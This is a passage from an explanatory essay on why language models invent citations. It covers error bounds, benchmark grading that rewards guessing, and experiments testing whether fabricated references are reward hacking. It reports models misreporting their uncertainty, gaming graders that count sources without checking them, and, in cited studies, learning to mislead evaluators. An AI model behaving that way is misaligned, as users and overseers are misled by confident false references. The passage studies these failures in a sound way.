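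The lower bound on errors described earlier grew out of this work. Suppose the training text contains n statements of some arbitrary kind, all of them true, and m of them appear exactly once. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, m/n estimates the share of future statements of that kind that the model hasn't seen. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match the frequencies in real text, has to leave about that much probability for unseen statements. It can't tell the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods. Leaving out two terms that are usually small,

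hallucination rate ≥ m/n − miscalibration.

Kalai and Vempala don't think this explains invented references, because even a paper that nobody cites often appears on the author's CV, on an institution's website and in several indexes. If only 2% of references appeared once (a made-up figure), the bound would be about 2%, whereas Topaz and colleagues found fabrications in 35.3% of responses from the 2026 models. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store every reference. Niimi's results fit this, since GPT-4.1 came close to verbatim recall only for papers with about 1,200 citations.

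The bound also describes text that a model writes without a prompt. A request for eight papers on a narrow subject pushes the model towards the works that appear least often in its training text, so errors could be common even if most references appear there many times.

None of this theory involves belief. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on the same framework, points out that the framework counts any statement that the source of the training text can produce as a "fact". By that definition, Elsevier's invented formatting example is a fact, because hundreds of bibliographies contain it. Kalai and Vempala write that a model that contradicts its training data "may be said to *lie*", but a model can lie in that sense without disbelieving what it says or intending to mislead.

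### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guesses

Later training could in principle remove these errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. They think assistants keep guessing largely because of how developers grade them.

Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of uncertainty. A model with credence p in its best answer scores p points on average by giving it and 0 by abstaining, so guessing scores higher even when p is 0.01. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues, who compare this to students bluffing in exams, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gives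 partial credit.

They propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with the threshold t stated in the instructions. The average score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying this by 1 − t gives p − t, so answering has a higher average score than "I don't know", which scores 0, only when the model's credence is greater than t. The table shows the average score for answering at four thresholds.

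| Credence in the answer | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The paper prints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

If a model assigns a reference a 30% chance of being real, citing it raises the model's expected score under ordinary right-or-wrong grading but lowers it under any of the penalties. Right-or-wrong grading therefore rewards the model for misreporting its uncertainty.

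OpenAI's post about the paper by Kalai and colleagues compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, but if each right answer earned a point and each error lost one, it would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4. The newer model gave two fewer right answers per 100 questions but 49 fewer wrong ones, which suggests that it mostly declined when it would have been wrong. These are different models, though, so the comparison can't show how either would have scored if it had declined as often as the other.

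The case against benchmarks is an argument about incentives, not an experiment. Vempala called the work of Kalai and colleagues "entirely theoretical" when he presented it in a talk. Benchmark scores don't change a model by themselves, but they influence what developers train for.

Telling a model to answer only when it is sure doesn't always prevent wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Naser's request to cite only papers the model was confident exist had the same weakness, because it set no confidence threshold and no penalty for errors.

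References make the incentive stronger, because a grader can see at a glance that an answer has sources but has to look them up to know whether they exist. Suppose a grader checks a fraction c of references and gives full credit to the rest. With the same penalty for each error it catches, the average score for a reference becomes

1 − c(1 − p)/(1 − t).

Suppose a grader gives one point for a real reference, subtracts nine for a fake one, and gives zero if the model cites nothing. If the grader checks every reference, citing raises the model's expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident that the work exists. If the grader checks one reference in ten and gives every unchecked reference a point, citing raises the expected score at any confidence above zero. The nine-point penalty then gives the model no reason to leave out even a reference that it thinks is almost certainly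 fake.

### The effect of asking for citations

Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. For citations, the goal is a well-sourced answer, and the stand-in is an answer that looks well sourced. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, which also includes the probe experiment on Tülu-3-8B, tests whether post-trained models behave as if they had learned to exploit the difference between the two.

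Naboulsi assembled 900 questions on US federal case law, science and medicine. A third are about well-known works, a third about real works with only 2 to 49 citations, and a third about works that don't exist. He checked the invented titles against four databases and rejected any that closely resembled an existing entry.

He put the questions to 12 open-weight models from three series, Tülu-3 8B, Tülu-3 70B and OLMo-2 13B. Each series has a base model and three later versions, one from each stage of post-training. Every model answered every question under four prompts:

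- The first contained only the question.
- The second also asked for at least two academic citations, with authors, year, title and a venue or DOI.
- The third asked for at least three substantive paragraphs and didn't mention sources.
- The fourth told the model to say so plainly if it wasn't certain that a source existed.

This produced 43,200 answers. Naboulsi counted an answer as a fabrication if at least one of its citations was fabricated, and as honest if it had no citations. He had publicly registered his predictions and analysis before collecting any answers.

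Asking for citations raised the estimated fabrication rate in post-trained models from 34.2% to 73.7%, but lowered it in base models from 9.0% to 0.8%. Length explains only a small part of the rise, although longer answers have room for more citations. In a slightly different calculation, asking post-trained models for a long answer raised the rate from 34.3% to 45.5%, while asking for citations raised it to 73.8%.

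When asked for citations, the base models mostly stopped citing anything, probably because a base model continues a document and has not learned to follow requests. The fall in base models therefore doesn't mean they were being careful.

The observed rates by type of question, for base and post-trained models together, show where the prompts made a difference.

| Works asked about | Question only | Two citations requested | Long answer requested | Permission to abstain |
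|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 16.2% | 44.9% | 13.8% | 11.4% |
| Obscure | 29.4% | 50.9% | 30.3% | 8.2% |
| Nonexistent | 55.0% | 60.8% | 68.1% | 13.9% |

Asking for citations increased fabrication most on questions about well-known works, where the models were most likely to know a real reference. One likely reason is that the prompt required at least two citations. A model that remembered one suitable paper still had to find another, and a single invented citation made the whole answer count as a fabrication. On questions about nonexistent works, models often fabricated even when not asked for sources, and asking for a long answer increased fabrication more than asking for citations did.

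Naboulsi accepts that ordinary instruction-following could explain the result. Post-trained models do what users ask more readily than base models, and a model that supplies two references on request without being able to check them will invent some, even if it isn't exploiting any reward. The length prompt rules out one alternative explanation, but the design can't distinguish compliance from reward hacking.

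Permission to abstain cut the share of answers that cited anything from 67.7% to 31.9%. The share containing a fabrication fell proportionally more, from an average of about 34% across the three types of question to about 11%. Dividing these figures gives an estimate that fabrications appeared in about half of the citing answers before and about 35% after, so the models left out fabricated citations somewhat more often than real ones.

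This partly selective drop suggests that the models had some information about which questions they could answer. But they could have produced it by recognising unfamiliar topics, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with unfamiliar names, without judging whether a particular work existed. An answer can also omit citations without admitting uncertainty.

### How far to trust the numbers

The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. The automated judge, a language model with web search, decided whether many of the citations were fabricated. Naboulsi checked a sample and found that 80% of the citations it had called fabricated were in fact fabricated. He was the only human annotator, so nobody has tested whether a second person would agree with his labels.

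An earlier check against databases also failed. The first version of the analysis accepted the citations that this check confirmed as real without further review, but Naboulsi found that 8 in a sample of 20 were fabricated. He then sent 6,852 such citations to the judge and corrected the results. Without the correction, the rise in post-trained models is from 31.7% to 57.2%, much smaller but still large.

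The 12 models have between 8 and 70 billion parameters, and none is a closed frontier system. In a pilot, Naboulsi tried the same prompts on one small closed model, and asking for a long answer increased fabrication more than asking for citations did. He treats this result as exploratory, but it is a reason not to assume that the leading models of 2026 would respond like the open ones.

### When the habit appears in training

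On questions about obscure works, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the final stage of post-training. Most of the rise came at the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Across all questions, the odds of a fabrication were 10 times the base model's after this stage and 17 times the base model's after the second, in which a model learns from preferences between answers. The final stage made no further difference.

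This timing doesn't fit a simple reward-hacking account well, because no grader scores the model's own answers in supervised fine-tuning, so there is no score to exploit. A more natural explanation is that the examples taught the models what an assistant's answers look like. If the examples include references that the model never learned, it may learn to supply references whether or not it knows any. Preference training could have strengthened the habit during the later rise from 10 to 17, but Naboulsi did not vary the examples or the rewards, so his results can't show what caused either step.

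His main prediction about training also failed. He expected fabrication to rise most steeply for obscure works, where he thought the temptation to invent would be greatest. With each training stage, the odds of fabrication grew by a factor only 1.09 times as large for obscure works as for well-known ones (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21). With 12 models, the test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he predicted, so he added three more models. This raised the chance to 83%, and the estimate fell to 0.93, slightly in the opposite direction from his prediction.

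The failed prediction is evidence against the idea that models invent citations strategically when they detect a hard question, and weaker evidence against reward hacking in general. Naboulsi reasoned that a model should treat obscure and nonexistent works alike if it fabricates only because it can't recall a work, and differently if training rewarded fabrication. But a model that has learned nothing about an obscure paper can't tell it from a nonexistent one, whatever its training rewarded. A general habit of supplying sources would raise fabrication for every type of question, which is roughly what happened.

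Qwen2.5-72B, one of the three added models, also broke the pattern for base models. When asked for citations, its base version fabricated in 71.7% of its answers, up from 47.8%. The rate fell in the other three base models, in one case from 23.0% to 0.2%. With Qwen included, the estimated rate for base models barely changes, from 11.9% to 10.1%, while the rise in post-trained models stays about the same.

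Naboulsi doesn't know why this base model behaves like a post-trained one. Its training text may have contained many questions with answers, and it could have learned this behavior just by predicting that text. If so, a model can learn to invent citations on request without post-training.

### More citations or less accurate ones

Training could increase fabrication by making models cite more often, less accurately, or both. Chen and colleagues eliminated the first possibility by requiring every model to give a fixed number of references in a set format. They compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B on 50 computer science topics. The table lists how often each field was correct.

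| Field | Base, 5 references | Post-trained, 5 references | Base, 15 references | Post-trained, 15 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 57.1% | 55.2% | 32.5% | 34.4% |
| Authors | 19.2% | 15.5% | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Year | 51.9% | 47.3% | 34.0% | 33.8% |
| Venue | 38.9% | 33.0% | 26.6% | 25.9% |
| DOI | 27.7% | 33.3% | 17.7% | 20.2% |

The base and post-trained versions were about equally accurate when asked for 15 references. When asked for five, the base version did somewhat better on most fields and the post-trained version did better on DOIs. The number of references requested affected accuracy much more than post-training did. Titles were correct more than half the time in requests for five references, but only about a third of the time in requests for 15. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and then fell sharply. Training that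 encourages longer lists would therefore increase fabrication even if the model's memory stayed the same.

Together with Naboulsi's results, this suggests that post-training makes models more willing to cite without making each citation much less accurate. Naboulsi also reports how often each model cited anything, so we can check this against his figures. The last column below divides the fabrication rate by the citing rate to estimate roughly how often an answer that cited something contained a fabrication. The figures cover all four prompts.

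| Series | Stage | Answers with any citation | Answers with a fabrication | Fabrications among citing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 13B | Base | 5.3% | 3.3% | 62% |
| OLMo-2 13B | Fine-tuned on examples | 54.9% | 34.1% | 62% |
| OLMo-2 13B | Final | 76.3% | 48.9% | 64% |
| Tülu-3 8B | Base | 21.3% | 9.4% | 44% |
| Tülu-3 8B | Fine-tuned on examples | 61.5% | 35.6% | 58% |
| Tülu-3 8B | Final | 80.3% | 52.8% | 66% |
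| Tülu-3 70B | Base | 18.7% | 9.0% | 48% |
| Tülu-3 70B | Fine-tuned on examples | 66.6% | 28.5% | 43% |
| Tülu-3 70B | Final | 84.2% | 40.7% | 48% |

In OLMo-2 and the larger Tülu-3, the last column hardly changes between the base model and the final one, although the final models fabricated far more often overall. Nearly all of the increase came from the final models citing more often. The base models look honest mainly because they seldom cited, and when they did, about half or more of those answers contained a fabrication.

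The smaller Tülu-3's share, by contrast, rose from 44% to 66%. Part of the rise may be due to its citing answers containing more citations (an average of 1.24 in the base model and 1.75 in the final one), which gave each answer more chances to include an invented work. The model may also have become less accurate.

These shares are only a rough guide, because the models chose when to cite. The base version of OLMo-2 cited something in about 190 of its 3,600 answers, and those questions may have been unusually easy or hard for it. If a base model cites only when it remembers something, and the final model keeps the same share while also citing on harder questions, then its accuracy has improved. To find out, researchers would need to give base and post-trained models the same questions and require both to cite.

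Chen and colleagues did that, but for only one pair of models. Their base model is also a Qwen model, and Naboulsi's Qwen base model was the one that already behaved as if it had been post-trained. A pair from another family might differ more.

Post-training can also damage a model's recall. DeepSeek trained versions of several Qwen models on the written reasoning of its R1 model. Chen and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter version got 10.9% of titles right in lists of 15, compared with 29.1% for the ordinary post-trained Qwen model of the same size. So the claim that training mainly affects willingness to cite holds for standard post-training in these few models, but not for every kind of post-training.

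### A grader that counts citations

If training does reward invented citations, some grader must rate the answers that contain them higher. Naboulsi built a simple grader that used four features of an answer: the number of citations, whether they followed a standard format, whether the authors' names looked plausible, and whether the venues did. It had no information about whether the works existed. He trained it on Tülu-3 answers and tested it on pairs of OLMo-2 answers, one from the base model and one from the final model. It chose the final model's answer in 86% of the pairs.

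This preference came almost entirely from the number of citations. When Naboulsi kept only the pairs in which both answers had the same number, the rate fell to 52%, and most of those pairs were ties. The result supports the idea that a grader that counts sources without checking them will favour a model that fabricates more. It is not evidence that convincing names and journals are what fools an evaluator.

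That evidence is limited by how the grader was trained. Half of the training answers came from base models and half from post-trained ones, so the grader seems to have learned to recognise post-trained answers by their citations. It could then easily pick out the final OLMo-2 model, because the base model hardly ever cited anything. This shows that a preference for citations would favour the final models, but not that the people or reward models involved in their training rated answers with citations higher. Testing this would require scoring pairs of answers with developers' reward models, with some references replaced by invented ones.

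### What a habit of guessing means for sincerity

If training did teach a model to guess, we would expect the model to have some information about how likely its candidate citations are to be right, but not to use that information when deciding whether to cite. Right-or-wrong grading rewards picking the answer most likely to be right. It doesn't reward working out whether that answer is likely enough to state, because the model should answer either way.

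If training rewards invented citations, many of the citations a model gives without hedging would misreport its uncertainty or, if it has no view about whether the works exist, be closer to claims made without regard for truth. Penalizing errors would reward the model for using its confidence to decide what to cite, so it might start to withhold doubtful references without learning anything new about which papers exist.

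A model that habitually guesses can still be sincerely wrong. If it always gives its best answer, it will sometimes have high credence in a false one. Training could also change the model's beliefs along with its behaviour, which Evans and colleagues call strategic delusion. The reward explains only why the model cites works, so we need separate evidence of whether it believes a particular work exists.

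The comparison with students is helpful up to a point. A student who bluffs in an essay knows she is unsure and hopes the examiner won't notice, but a guess on a multiple-choice test deceives nobody, because everyone knows that candidates guess. Similarly, if a user asked for best guesses, an invented reference would be a mistake but wouldn't misreport anything. Schwartz, however, thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine, so he had no reason to read its cases as guesses. Stating a confidence threshold in the question, as Kalai and colleagues recommend, would establish for both the user and the model how much confidence an answer expresses.

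### Incentive without intent

Training could favour invented citations even if the model doesn't intend to mislead the reader or represent the cited works as nonexistent. If graders prefer answers with sources and don't check them, each round of training makes such answers more likely, whether or not the sources exist. Similarly, some butterflies have wing spots that look like eyes. The spots are common because they frighten birds, but a butterfly has no plan to deceive a bird and no beliefs about what the bird will think.

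The resulting citations could still be lies in Evans and colleagues' selection-based sense, but they would not be strategic deception as Shi and colleagues define it. Naboulsi does not claim that models deceive either. He notes that a model could fabricate citations even if nothing inside it distinguished real references from invented ones.

Reward can produce something closer to intent in other settings. Naboulsi discusses work by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, who found that models trained on human feedback learned to mislead evaluators although nobody had trained them to. He also describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model on 80 tasks whose grading it could exploit. They flagged reasoning aimed at pleasing the grader in 27% of episodes. A model that reasons about its grader has some of what strategic deception requires. But neither experiment was about citations,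 and the Anthropic researchers chose their tasks to encourage this behaviour.

To find out whether reward causes fabricated citations, researchers would have to vary the reward. They could train two copies of the same model, one with a grader that looks up every reference and the other with a grader that only counts them. If the second copy invented more works, the difference in grading would be the cause. Researchers would still have to test for intent separately, for example by varying whether each copy expects the reader to check its sources.
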